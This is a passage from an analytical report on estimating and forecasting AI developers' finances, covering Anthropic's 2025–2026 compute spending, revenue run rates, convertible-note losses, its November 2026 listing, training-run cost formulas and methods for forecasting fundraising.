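Anthropic's compute figure includes the cost of free Claude use, which Epoch AI's method could miss because that cost is neither training nor part of serving paying customers. Tom's Hardware estimates that free use cost at most $119 million in the first half of 2025, or 5% of Anthropic's compute bill. At that share, free use would cost at most about $370 million over the full year, which could explain most of the $530 million error.

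Epoch AI's split between training and serving is harder to test. It assigned 40% of compute to serving customers in 2025. Tom's Hardware puts the share at no more than 44% in the first half of that year and 27% in the first half of 2026, so 40% is plausible. But Anthropic runs all its compute as one shared pool and doesn't disclose how it divides the cost, so the accounts support the $6.8 billion total much better than the $4.1 billion for training.

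The error in total expenses also changes the percentages. Epoch AI's figures put R&D compute at 42% of Anthropic's expenses. If the $4.1 billion is right, the true share was 32%.

### How a $9 billion run rate fits with $4.59 billion of revenue

Anthropic's run rate was $9 billion at the end of 2025, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (2026). That is nearly twice its revenue for the year because Anthropic, like Larch, grew rapidly. A year's revenue is the average of the run rate during the year, so an analyst can check one figure against the other.

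Weber and Renbarger (2025), in *Frontier Model Competition Is Wide Open as Anthropic Closes the Gap*, put the run rate at about $1 billion at the start of the year. Rising from $1 billion to $9 billion at a steady percentage means growing by about 20% a month. The revenue that results is the increase in the run rate divided by the natural logarithm (ln) of the growth factor:

revenue = (9 − 1) ÷ ln(9 ÷ 1) = 8 ÷ 2.197 = $3.64 billion

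This is about a fifth below the actual figure because percentage growth was faster early in the year, which meant more months at a high level of sales. The run rate reached $2 billion by the end of March and $3 billion by the end of May, according to Salkunrakentaja's *Tekoälyfirma Anthropic on ällistyttävässä kasvuvauhdissa* (2025), which cites Reuters. Growth was about 26% a month through March but averaged 17% a month from June to December.

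| Assumed path of the run rate in 2025 | Implied revenue |
|---|---|
| Same percentage growth every month | $3.6 billion |
| Steady percentage growth between the reported figures | $4.0 billion |
| The same until May, then equal dollar increases each month | $4.3 billion |
| Equal dollar increases every month, all year | $5.0 billion |
| Actual revenue | $4.59 billion |

An analyst who knew only the first and last run rates could have used the first and fourth rows as a range, and the true figure would have fallen inside it. Rounding in the reported run rates could also account for some of the remaining difference.

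Anthropic's later run rates fit its accounts well too. Anthropic (2026) announced on 28 May that its run rate had passed $47 billion earlier that month. Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* reports revenue of $11.56 billion for April to June, equivalent to $46.2 billion a year. Figures in Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026) imply a run rate of $71 billion at the end of September, only 5% above the third quarter's annualized revenue of $68 billion. A run rate is less misleading when it is compared with one quarter rather than a whole year, and when growth is slower.

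Confusing a year's revenue with a run rate can still cause a bigger error than any in Epoch AI's estimate. Asianet Newsable's *Why Anthropic’s IPO Might Just Be Juicier Than OpenAI’s*, published near the end of 2025, included a table that listed Anthropic's projected revenue for the year as $7 billion, which was 53% too high. The article's text cited a Financial Times figure of $4.2 billion, which was 8% too low. The $7 billion was probably a run rate, since the table also listed OpenAI's revenue as $20 billion, the number its chief executive, Sam Altman, had used for annualized revenue at the end of the year.

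### Estimates of profit

Profit is harder to estimate than revenue because it is the difference between revenue and costs, so a small percentage error in either can produce a large one in profit. Futurum Group reported that Anthropic had told investors before the filing to expect second-quarter revenue of $10.9 billion and an operating profit of $559 million. Revenue was 6% higher than projected and costs were about 2% higher, but operating profit was 74% higher, at $974 million.

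This was the company's own forecast, made during the quarter. Outsiders who had to infer margins did much worse. In June, PitchBook (2026) used compute data to estimate Anthropic's second-quarter gross margin at about 44%. But Anthropic spent only $2.38 billion on serving customers in the entire first half. Even if all of that spending had fallen in the second quarter, the margin would have been 79%.

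PitchBook may have attributed too much of Anthropic's compute to serving customers, but that can't fully explain its low margin estimate. Anthropic earned $2.08 in revenue for every dollar it spent on compute that quarter, so its margin would be 52% even if all of that compute went to serving customers. The error matters because PitchBook also used its margin estimate to judge whether Anthropic was worth $965 billion.

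### Why Anthropic reported a loss of $80.7 billion

Anthropic's net loss for the first half of 2026 was $80.7 billion, almost five times its revenue. About $72.4 billion of this came from a rise in the value of convertible notes and similar instruments. The notes, which Anthropic had issued to Amazon, Google and others, gained value as its shares did. Because the notes counted as debt, Anthropic had to record the increase as a loss.

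Suppose a developer called Larch borrows $100 million through a note that the lender can exchange for 1% of Larch's shares. At a valuation of $10 billion, those shares are worth $100 million. If the valuation rises to $50 billion, they are worth $500 million, and Larch records a loss of $400 million even though its bank balance hasn't changed. If the lender takes the shares, Larch no longer has to repay the note.

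Larch's other shareholders bear the cost of the increase. The lender gets $500 million of shares for $100 million, so the others own less of a company that has become more valuable. An analyst can't work out from this how much Larch spent on chips or staff.

Anthropic's operating loss is a better guide to its business than its net loss, because the operating loss excludes changes in the value of the notes. Hindustan Times reports the charge for those changes in each year since 2023.

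| Period | Operating loss | Charge for notes and similar instruments | Net loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $0.6 billion | $1.0 billion | $1.5 billion |
| 2024 | $3.0 billion | $5.4 billion | $8.3 billion |
| 2025 | $8.1 billion | $34.3 billion | $42.0 billion |
| First half of 2026 | $0.7 billion | $72.4 billion | $80.7 billion |

In the first three rows, the operating loss and the charge together account for the whole net loss, with small gains elsewhere. In the first half of 2026, they leave about $7.7 billion unaccounted for. Other charges must have exceeded that amount, because Muppidi and Hirsch report that Anthropic also earned more than $1 billion in interest on its cash. Most of these other charges were probably not payments for running the business, since Zvi reports a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion for the half-year.

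The operating loss shrank to less than a tenth of its 2025 level while the net loss nearly doubled. Anyone looking only at the net loss would conclude that Anthropic's business was getting worse when it was approaching profitability. Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* makes a related mistake by attributing the half-year's net loss largely to data-center computing costs. Anthropic spent about $8.9 billion on compute in total during that period, which could explain only a ninth of the loss.

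The charge kept growing after June, reaching $94.3 billion for 2026 in the amended prospectus, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. An estimate of spending should leave out the charge. An estimate of funding should include only the cash that investors originally paid for the notes.

### Money raised and money spent

By the end of June 2026, Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion and still held $131.7 billion, including $19.3 billion in short-term investments. Its operating expenses from the start of 2023 to June 2026 were about $33.6 billion, calculated by adding each period's revenue to its operating loss. Using the amount raised as an estimate of spending would give more than four times that figure. Subtracting the money still held from the amount raised gives $9.4 billion, which is about 70% too low because customers paid Anthropic $21.3 billion over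 the same period.

The $33.6 billion only approximates cash spending. It includes shares given to staff, which involved no cash, and leaves out equipment purchases that Anthropic hadn't yet charged as an expense. Those purchases can't have been very large, because everything Anthropic owned apart from its cash and short-term investments was on its books at $15.7 billion.

Anthropic held so much cash partly because it had only just received it. It raised $95 billion, about two-thirds of the total, in the first half of 2026, and announced the largest round less than five weeks before the end of June. A funding total is a better guide to what a developer will be able to buy in the next few years than to what it has already bought.

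### The November listing

Anthropic priced its shares at $83 on 18 November 2026, and trading began the next day. The offering was the largest stock market listing on record, raising $81.3 billion. Not all of the money went to the company. Observer's *Dario Amodei Takes Anthropic to Wall Street in Record $81 Billion IPO* (2026) breaks down the proceeds as follows:

| Part of the deal | Amount | Who receives it |
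|---|---|---|
| New shares sold to the public | $79.4 billion | Anthropic |
| Existing shares sold to the public | $2.0 billion | The seven founders |
| New shares sold privately to seven technology companies | $26 billion | Anthropic |

Anthropic's IPO totaled $107.3 billion, and the company expected to keep about $104.8 billion after fees. Mascarenhas and Lipschultz's *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion, surpassing SpaceX's record debut* opens by attributing the $107.3 billion to Anthropic and its founders together. That is accurate, but readers could easily mistake the figure for the company's proceeds.

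Google and Nvidia agreed to buy $10 billion each in the private sale, and AMD $2.5 billion. Microsoft, Broadcom, the memory-chip maker Micron and the chip manufacturer TSMC took the rest. Google's and AMD's purchases count toward amounts they had already promised to invest in Anthropic, so an analyst who has recorded those promises should mark $12.5 billion of them as paid instead of adding it again. All seven buyers make chips or sell cloud computing, so some of the money may return to them as sales.

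The banks that managed the sale have a 30-day option to buy another 147 million shares, which would add about $12 billion to the total at the offer price. A similar option may explain why reports differ on how much SpaceX raised in its listing. Most give $75 billion, but Hindustan Times gives $86 billion, about what SpaceX would have raised if its banks had bought an extra 15%.

Even official figures can go out of date within days. On 17 November, Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) offered 801 million new shares at $70 to $78 each, which would have raised $56 billion to $63 billion. A day later, Anthropic sold 956 million at $83. The shares closed their first day of trading at $97, but that gain went to the buyers rather than to Anthropic.

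Anthropic held $131.8 billion at the end of September, so the deal would take its cash to roughly $237 billion, not counting any fourth-quarter changes. That is more than three times the purchase commitments due within a year. Some of the proceeds will pay taxes on employees' share awards, so not all of the money raised for expansion will go to compute.

### What the test says about other developers

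A 7% error for Anthropic in one year doesn't show that compute estimates for other developers are usually within 7%. Epoch AI also had unusually good information, since it was using leaked company figures with only a few weeks of the year left. The comparison mostly tests how accurate those figures were and whether they covered the same costs as the accounts.

The lesson about costs is the most likely to apply to other companies. Estimates of OpenAI's spending also rely heavily on reported revenue and losses. Its reported operating loss of $10.9 billion for the third quarter of 2026 leaves out shares given to staff, so adding that loss to revenue gives only a minimum for total expenses. But the 23% error in the estimate of Anthropic's costs shouldn't be used to correct that figure, because half of the error came from one lawsuit.

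The two companies also count sales through cloud platforms differently, which complicates the comparison. Anthropic treats the cloud companies' fees as an expense, and its fees to them and other partners rose by $2.7 billion between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. Under OpenAI's method, Anthropic would report lower revenue and lower expenses, but the same operating loss. This makes the two companies' losses easier to compare than their total spending.

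The test provides almost no evidence about the estimates for Google DeepMind or Meta Superintelligence Labs, because an error in either lab's estimated share of its parent company's compute wouldn't show up in Anthropic's accounts. PitchBook's estimate is a reason for caution about both, because it shows how far off a financial figure inferred from compute data can be. MiniMax and Z.ai don't provide another test, because Epoch AI took their figures directly from listing documents.

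OpenAI's planned listing should allow a second comparison. That comparison will be most useful if forecasters publish their estimates of OpenAI's revenue, compute and other costs before the prospectus appears, and state whether each total includes shares given to staff and legal settlements.

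## Estimating how much of the money goes into training models

Anthropic's accounts show how much it spent on compute, but not how much of that compute was used to train the models it sells. Developers use R&D compute for final training runs and for experiments, which include generating synthetic training data and training models they never release. Because developers rarely publish how they divide their compute, analysts first separate R&D compute from the compute used to serve customers, then estimate how much of the R&D compute went to final runs.

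Epoch AI has the figures for the first step for three developers.

| Developer | Period | R&D compute | Serving customers | R&D share of compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% |
| MiniMax | January to September 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% |
| Z.ai | January to June 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% |

Z.ai's share is the highest mainly because it sold so little. But a developer's share can rise even as its sales grow, as Anthropic's did. Tom's Hardware estimates from the prospectus that training, research and internal use took at least 52% of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2025 and at least 66% a year later. Over that year, Anthropic's revenue grew 14-fold, while the cost of serving customers grew only 2.3-fold.

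Not all R&D compute goes to training. Anthropic had over 30,000 AI agents doing research and engineering on its internal platform at once, according to Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026). Running those agents takes compute, just as serving customers does. Anthropic also calculated that 6% of its R&D compute went to safety work in one week of July 2026.

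### The share that goes to final training runs

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated the share of R&D compute spending that OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai used to train their released models. They estimated how many operations the training took, converted the operations into dollars, and divided by each company's R&D compute spending. Because a developer pays for a model months before releasing it, they matched each period of spending with the models released one quarter later.

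| Developer | Period | R&D compute | Share for final runs | Implied cost of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | About $480 million |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | About $32 million |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | About $27 million |

MiniMax's share is the least certain. Much of it comes from one video model, Hailuo 02, which could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models, the share drops to 12.2%, though that is too low because the R&D total still includes experiments for them. Epoch AI also gives conflicting totals for MiniMax's R&D compute, $141 million for twelve months and $142 million for the last nine of those months. If MiniMax spent as much in the missing quarter as in an average quarter of 2025, final runs took about 17% of R&D compute.

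Z.ai's share may also be too high, because its R&D figure leaves out the cost of chips it owns. Correcting either problem would make final training runs an even smaller part of spending. But final runs probably account for a larger share of computing operations than of spending, because experiments leave chips idle more often.

If most of the cost lies in finding out what works, a competitor that learns the answer could build a similar model for much less. Developers that trail the frontier should then spend a larger share of their R&D compute on final runs. MiniMax fits this prediction but Z.ai doesn't, and Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to draw a conclusion.

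### Calculating the cost of one run

An analyst who knows roughly how many operations a final training run took can estimate its cost:

cost = operations ÷ (chip speed × utilization × 3,600) × hourly price

Operations are the calculations that the chips perform during training. Chip speed is the maximum number of operations one chip can perform per second. Utilization is the fraction of that speed the chip achieves in practice, which is below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. The 3,600 converts seconds into hours.

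Take a run of 10^26 operations on chips with a top speed of 10^15 operations per second, about the speed of an Nvidia H100 using 16-bit numbers. At 40% utilization:

1. Each chip performs 4 × 10^14 operations per second.
2. The run needs 10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds.
3. Dividing by 3,600 gives about 69 million chip-hours. A cluster of 100,000 chips would finish in 29 days.
4. At $2 to $3 per chip-hour, the run costs about $140 million to $210 million.

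The table changes one input at a time.

| Change to the example | Chip-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69 million | $140 million to $210 million |
| 3 × 10^25 operations | 21 million | $42 million to $63 million |
| 3 × 10^26 operations | 208 million | $420 million to $625 million |
| Chip speed of 2 × 10^15 | 35 million | $70 million to $105 million |
| Utilization of 20% | 139 million | $280 million to $420 million |
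| Price of $1.14 an hour | 69 million | $79 million |
| Price of $5.71 an hour | 69 million | $400 million |

Each of these changes is realistic. The H100 can perform nearly 2 × 10^15 operations per second with less precise 8-bit numbers, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. Denain and Wu assume utilization of only 15% to 35% for most training at MiniMax and Z.ai, because the chips sold in China had slower memory and connections. Anthropic seemed to pay $10,000 a year per H100-equivalent in early 2026, which is $1.14 an hour, and $5.71 an hour is the most it could have paid under its original SpaceX contract.

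Errors in several inputs multiply. 10^26 operations cost about $40 million with the faster chip speed and the lowest price, but about $790 million with 20% utilization and the highest price.

Reinforcement learning makes the estimate harder still. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and the training process rewards its successes. The chips spend much of their time generating the attempts, which uses them inefficiently. Denain and Wu put utilization in this stage at 5% to 20% in their main text but 1% to 10% in their appendix. If half of the operations in the example were reinforcement learning at 10% utilization, the run would need 174 million chip-hours and cost $350 million to $520 million, with reinforcement learning accounting for 80% of the cost.

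The formula can be checked against one public statement. In a note quoted by Willison (2025), Wharton professor Ethan Mollick wrote that Anthropic had told him Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train and was not a 10^26-operation model. At the example's speed, utilization and prices, $30 million buys 1.4 × 10^25 to 2.2 × 10^25 operations. This is below 10^26, so it agrees with Anthropic's description, but the description is too vague for a close test.

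### Anthropic's disclosure of December 2026

Outside estimates of training operations can also be badly wrong. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published on 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, stated that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that set new performance records, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Many took far fewer. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, said that people often overestimate the compute needed to train the company's models, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

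*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), citing McCandlish, points out that the limit covers reinforcement learning as well as earlier training. With the example's inputs, the upper limit on the cost of most of the year's Claude models is therefore $140 million to $210 million each. Anthropic spent at least $5.9 billion on training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026 alone, enough for about 28 training runs at $210 million each.

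Vladimir Nesov, who publishes estimates of training runs, revised one of his own in a reply to backslashN. He had guessed that Anthropic's Opus 4 models began with runs of 3 × 10^26 operations, which is at least three times too high if those models are among the ones Kaplan described. He had based the guess partly on Anthropic's prices and likely profit margins. He now suspects that he overestimated both the size of the models and how efficiently Anthropic's chips run when serving customers.

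Nesov also notes that "most" allows for exceptions. Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's largest models, may well have exceeded 10^26 operations. He guesses that an even larger run, which Anthropic has delayed until January 2027, will take about 1.5 × 10^27 operations. That run would use as much compute as fifteen runs of 10^26 and cost $2.1 billion to $3.1 billion with the example's inputs. Kaplan's statement is therefore good evidence about a typical Claude model, but much weaker evidence about Anthropic's total spending on final runs.

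### Why investment is a poor proxy for training scale

A developer may keep new investment in the bank, spend it on staff or use it to serve customers. Most of what it spends on R&D compute pays for experiments, and the rest may cover several models. Some forecasts overlook this when they assume that if investment in a developer triples, its next model will take three times as much training.

Anthropic's figures for the first half of 2026 show how much these steps matter. If the company had put its entire $5.9 billion into one final run, the formula would give roughly 3 × 10^27 to 4 × 10^27 operations. If final runs took 9.6% of R&D compute, as they did at OpenAI in 2024, they would total about 3 × 10^26 to 4 × 10^26. Divided equally among four models, that is roughly 10^26 each or somewhat less, which is compatible with Kaplan's statement. Both the 9.6% and the four models are assumptions,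 so this doesn't reveal how Anthropic divides its compute, but it does show that a company can invest billions and still have fairly small final runs.

Forecasters who use investment to predict how capable models will become also have to account for developers finding ways to do more with the same compute. Epoch AI estimates in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls about sixfold each year. A capability level that took 10^26 operations to reach one year would take about 1.7 × 10^25 the next, which would cut the cost in the example to between $23 million and $35 million. Capability could therefore keep rising quickly even if investment stopped growing.

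Reinforcement learning also weakens the link between capability and pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Kaplan compared models' pretraining loss, a measure of their prediction errors, with their scores on Anthropic's internal capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had nearly the same loss, but GPT-4o scored 127 and o1 scored 142.5, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than both but scored 137, below o1. Anthropic tested the models in different configurations, so the scores are not perfectly comparable.

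Kaplan was responding to OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, in which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argues that pretraining is the best guide to progress. Pachocki sees reinforcement learning as drawing out abilities that a model acquires in pretraining, and notes that striking abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity appeared once losses fell below 0.8. Even if Pachocki is right, investment would be a poor proxy for progress, because better methods also lower the loss. Radar Digital reports that the research group METR found OpenAI's loss had fallen four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than between 2022 and 2025. OpenAI's spending on compute did not speed up nearly as much.

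Compute is still important, and Kaplan calls it perhaps the most important resource for AI research. More money lets a developer run more experiments, use more agents in its research and serve more customers. A funding forecast is therefore better evidence of a developer's total compute than of the size of its next model.

### How fast compute spending is growing

Anthropic's spending on compute is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold, according to Epoch AI. Anthropic spent $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or close to $40 billion at an annual rate. The company's prospectus supports the fourfold figure, since its compute and infrastructure costs quadrupled in the year to the second quarter of 2026, as Hindustan Times reports.

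OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple the previous year's amount, according to Epoch AI. Comparisons between the two companies are only approximate because they differ in how they treat the compute that cloud partners use to run their models. Epoch AI thinks this could change estimates of their capacity by 10% to 25%.

Spending can also grow faster or slower than computing power. Newer chips deliver more operations per dollar, so Epoch AI expects OpenAI's and Anthropic's computing power to grow about fourfold in 2026 even if the electricity their data centers use grows only 2.5- to 3-fold. Shortages make spending grow faster than computing power. Anthropic's compute bill rose by about 80% between the second and third quarters of 2026, but half of the third-quarter bill was for expensive short-term capacity.

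In *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024), Cottier, Rahman and colleagues estimated that the cost of the most expensive training runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. They counted energy and the part of the chips' value that each run used up. By this measure, GPT-4 cost about $40 million to train in 2023. They projected that the largest runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027.

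Kaplan's disclosure is consistent with that projection, which covers only the most expensive runs. Growth of 2.4-fold a year from GPT-4's $40 million gives about $550 million in 2026 and $1.3 billion in 2027, and the run that Nesov expects in January 2027 would cost even more. But developers can now release leading models without a run of that size. The largest runs also account for a shrinking share of a developer's compute spending, because the total has grown faster than the cost of those runs. If spending quadruples each year while the cost of the largest run grows 2.4-fold, that run's share falls by 40% a year. A $1.3 billion run would cost about 3% of Anthropic's annualized compute spending as of the third quarter of 2026.

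## Forecasting next year's investment

OpenAI's and Anthropic's spending on compute grows fairly steadily, but the money they raise comes in a few huge deals. In 2025 they closed three large equity rounds worth about $57 billion: $40 billion at OpenAI, and $3.5 billion and $13 billion at Anthropic. In 2026 they raised about $337 billion in five deals. OpenAI raised $122 billion and then $15 billion. Anthropic raised $30 billion, $65 billion and finally $105 billion, which includes the new shares in its November listing and a private share sale at the same time.

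With so few deals, a short delay to one can change a year's total. If Anthropic had listed in January 2027 instead of November 2026, the 2026 total would have been $232 billion, and 2027 would have begun with $105 billion already raised. Forecasters can reduce this problem by predicting a two-year total, or by estimating the size of each expected deal and its probability of closing within the year.

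There are four main ways to make the forecast: extend a trend, calculate what the developers need, estimate what investors and lenders can supply, or collect other people's judgments.

### Extending a trend

Extending a trend is a poor way to forecast fundraising totals, although it is easy and often hard to improve on when a quantity grows steadily. The two companies raised about six times as much in 2026 as in 2025, and another sixfold rise would mean $2 trillion in 2027. That is more than Anthropic's entire market value at the end of its first day of trading, which Marketplace's *Anthropic unseats SpaceX as biggest IPO ever* (2026) puts at roughly $1.75 trillion.

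Revenue trends have a better record. In February 2026, Epoch AI calculated that Anthropic's annualized revenue had grown tenfold a year since passing $1 billion, compared with 3.4-fold for OpenAI. If both trends continued, Anthropic would overtake OpenAI by the middle of 2026. Epoch AI called this an aggressive forecasting method because such fast growth often slows, and Anthropic's had already slowed to sevenfold a year since July 2025. It still thought Anthropic would probably take the lead in 2026 or 2027.

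Anthropic overtook OpenAI slightly earlier than forecast. OpenAI's revenue grew 18% from the first quarter to the second and about 50% from the second to the third, when it reached $10 billion, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI continues to report heavy losses as revenue rises*. These figures imply revenue of about $5.6 billion in the first quarter and $6.7 billion in the second.

| 2026 revenue | OpenAI | Anthropic |
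|---|---|---|
| First quarter | About $5.7 billion | $4.7 billion |
| Second quarter | About $6.7 billion | $11.6 billion |
| Third quarter | $10.0 billion | $17.0 billion |

Anthropic counts cloud sales at full price, but that doesn't explain its revenue lead over OpenAI. Its fees to cloud companies and other partners rose by $2.7 billion between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. The fees can't have exceeded its total revenue of about $1.2 billion in the earlier period, so they were at most $3.9 billion in the later one. Even if all of that fell in the second quarter, subtracting it would leave Anthropic with $7.7 billion in revenue for the quarter, still more than OpenAI's.

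The projected date was nearly right, although the projected growth rates were off. Anthropic's run rate rose from $9 billion to about $71 billion in nine months, or almost sixteenfold a year. OpenAI's revenue grew a little more slowly than Epoch AI had assumed. One reader had made a sensible but mistaken objection to such a steep trend, telling Epoch AI that Anthropic would probably grow three- to fivefold in 2026 and would be lucky to match OpenAI by the end of the year.

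Three months later, extending Anthropic's trend would have produced a large overestimate. Its revenue grew 145% from the first quarter to the second, then 47% from the second to the third (45% in the leaked figures that investors saw first). A forecaster who assumed another 145% increase would have predicted $28.3 billion for the third quarter, two-thirds more than Anthropic's actual revenue.

Even 47% probably overstates how fast Anthropic was growing by the end of the quarter. Its run rate had passed $65 billion by the end of July, according to Financial Express (2026), and was about $71 billion two months later. That is growth of 4.5% a month, or 14% a quarter. A forecast for 2027 depends heavily on which months' growth rate it extends.

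| Growth rate extended from the third quarter of 2026 | Anthropic's revenue in 2027 |
|---|---|
| 145% a quarter | $2.5 trillion |
| 47% a quarter | $284 billion |
| 4.5% a month | $109 billion |

*Anthropic's Q3 figures show a slowdown in growth* (Digitec, 2026) makes the middle calculation for the four quarters to September 2027 and gets about $200 billion, but predicts that growth will keep slowing.

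A better forecast depends on why growth slowed. Anthropic has said that customers wanted more than its computing capacity could supply. If that caused the slowdown, growth should recover as new data centers open. The other likely cause is competition. According to an AFP report on TechCentral.ie, OpenAI cut the price of one of its leading models by 80% in July, and freely downloadable models handled more than half of the text passing through the developer platform Vercel in August, up from 13% in April. But Anthropic still took nearly two-thirds of the money spent on Vercel, so cheap models were gaining traffic much faster than revenue.

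Older forecasts of training spending are now mostly of historical interest. In 2020, Ajeya Cotra assumed that the most expensive training run would cost about $1 billion by 2025. If costs grew 2.4-fold a year from GPT-4's $40 million, the 2025 figure would be only about $230 million. Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024) forecast training clusters costing tens of billions of dollars around 2026. That fits Epoch AI's estimate of $38 billion for a one-gigawatt data center, though developers use such a cluster for much more than one training run.

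### Calculating what a developer needs

A developer's need for outside money follows from its other cash flows:

external finance = operating costs + equipment and prepayments + debt repaid + planned rise in cash − receipts from customers

Every term is a cash amount for the same period, so operating costs leave out depreciation and shares given to staff. If a developer plans to use up savings, the planned rise in cash is negative.

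OpenAI, for example, expects revenue of $840 billion from 2026 through 2030 and plans to spend $856 billion on compute and infrastructure and $262 billion on everything else, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI projections point to a massive $278 billion cash burn through 2030*, which cites the Financial Times. Planned spending exceeds expected revenue by $278 billion. This gap, called cash burn, equals the external finance OpenAI needs if it repays no debt and ends the period with as much cash as it had at the start.

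The best starting point for a near-term forecast is OpenAI's latest quarterly results, which the company gave investors on 10 November 2026. Jin's *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion* reports the third-quarter losses and margins, from which we can calculate the costs.

| OpenAI | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $6.7 billion | $10.0 billion |
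| Adjusted operating costs | $16.8 billion | $20.9 billion |
| Adjusted operating loss | $10.1 billion | $10.9 billion |
| Loss per dollar of revenue | $1.50 | $1.09 |

The loss per dollar of revenue fell sharply, but the total loss grew because costs rose by $4.1 billion and revenue by only $3.3 billion.

Dina (2026), in *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*, gives a larger operating loss of $13.5 billion, also from the Financial Times. Interfax-Ukraine reports that the adjusted loss of $10.9 billion leaves out $2.6 billion of staff pay in shares, which accounts for the difference. The $10.9 billion figure is the right one for the formula.

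Reports also differ on OpenAI's run rate at the end of September. Gulf News' *OpenAI regains momentum with record $10b quarter* gives roughly $50 billion but mentions another report of $70 billion. The lower figure fits the accounts much better. At a run rate of $70 billion, OpenAI would have earned $5.8 billion in September, leaving $4.2 billion of the quarter's $10 billion for July and August. That would be slightly less per month than it earned in the second quarter.

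Four quarters like the third quarter would give OpenAI an adjusted loss of $43.6 billion. OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion in cash in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027, when it expects revenue to triple to $105 billion, according to CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026). The adjusted loss is close to these estimates partly by coincidence, because cash burn also includes equipment and prepayments, and OpenAI expects both revenue and costs to grow a great deal.

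Cash burn is hard to predict because it is the difference between two large numbers. If revenue in 2027 is 10% below OpenAI's plan and spending doesn't change, burn rises by $10.5 billion, or 26%. OpenAI's estimate of its 2026 burn has already been wrong in this way. The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) puts the new figure roughly 80% above an earlier estimate, which must have been about $25 billion.

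An even larger error comes from assuming that developers raise only what they are about to spend. OpenAI burned $45 billion in 2026, but investors committed $137 billion. Anthropic had positive cash flow in the first half of the year, yet it raised about $200 billion over the full year. Both companies were building up cash for later. A forecaster who assumed they planned no increase in cash would have predicted less than a fifth of the money they raised, even with perfect knowledge of their costs and revenue.

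The need method is therefore much better at predicting when a developer will have to raise money than how much it will raise when investors are eager.

### Estimating what investors and lenders can supply

A developer that sells shares receives roughly its valuation multiplied by the fraction of the company it sells. Recent deals give a range for that fraction.

| Deal in 2026 | Money for new shares | Valuation | Share of the company sold |
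|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February | $30 billion | $380 billion | 7.9% |
| OpenAI, March | $122 billion | $852 billion | 14.3% |
| Anthropic, May | $65 billion | $965 billion | 6.7% |
| SpaceX listing, June | $75 billion | $1.77 trillion | 4.2% |
| OpenAI, November | $15 billion | $1.25 trillion | 1.2% |
| Anthropic listing and private sale, November | $105 billion | $1.5 trillion | 7.0% |

Founders and existing investors don't want to give up much more of the company than they must, so the fraction sold is rarely very large. The method is therefore useful for ruling out unrealistic forecasts. For example, to raise $2 trillion in 2027, the two companies would have to sell well over half of themselves at their November valuations.

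The valuation is the weakest part of the forecast. *How High Can ANT Stock Go?* (Asianet Newsable, 2026) reports that the most optimistic analysts expect Anthropic's shares to reach $155 within two years, while Aswath Damodaran, a finance professor at New York University, values them at about $76. Selling another 5% of the company would raise about $140 billion at the higher price and $69 billion at the lower one.

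Past records are a poor guide to how much capital the market can supply. At the start of 2026, the largest listing in history was the oil company Saudi Aramco's, which raised $25.6 billion in 2019. Two listings within six months, by SpaceX and Anthropic, then each raised about three times as much. But the supply of capital can also shrink quickly, as it did in November, when OpenAI settled for about half of its original target.

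Borrowing by other companies also reduces the amount that developers have to raise themselves. The brokerage New Street Research expects cloud companies and suppliers to finance most of Anthropic's new capacity, according to CNA's *New Street starts Anthropic coverage with 'buy' rating*. Anthropic would pay upfront for only about 20% of the compute deployed through 2030, so New Street doesn't expect it to have major financing needs. A forecast of developers' external finance could therefore fall even as lenders put more money into AI than ever.

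### Collecting judgments

Forecasters, analysts and investors can use information that trends and formulas leave out, such as a rumor that a company has hired bankers. On a prediction market, they trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so a price of 60 cents implies a chance of about 60%.

Anthropic's listing can be used to test forecasts. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026) recorded prices on the prediction market Polymarket on 3 September, eleven weeks before the shares began trading on 19 November.

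| Event | Chance implied on 3 September | Did it happen? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic lists by 15 September | 0.4% | No |
| By 30 September | 7% | No |
| By 15 October | 57.5% | No |
| By 31 October | 88.5% | No |
| By 31 December | 95.5% | Yes |
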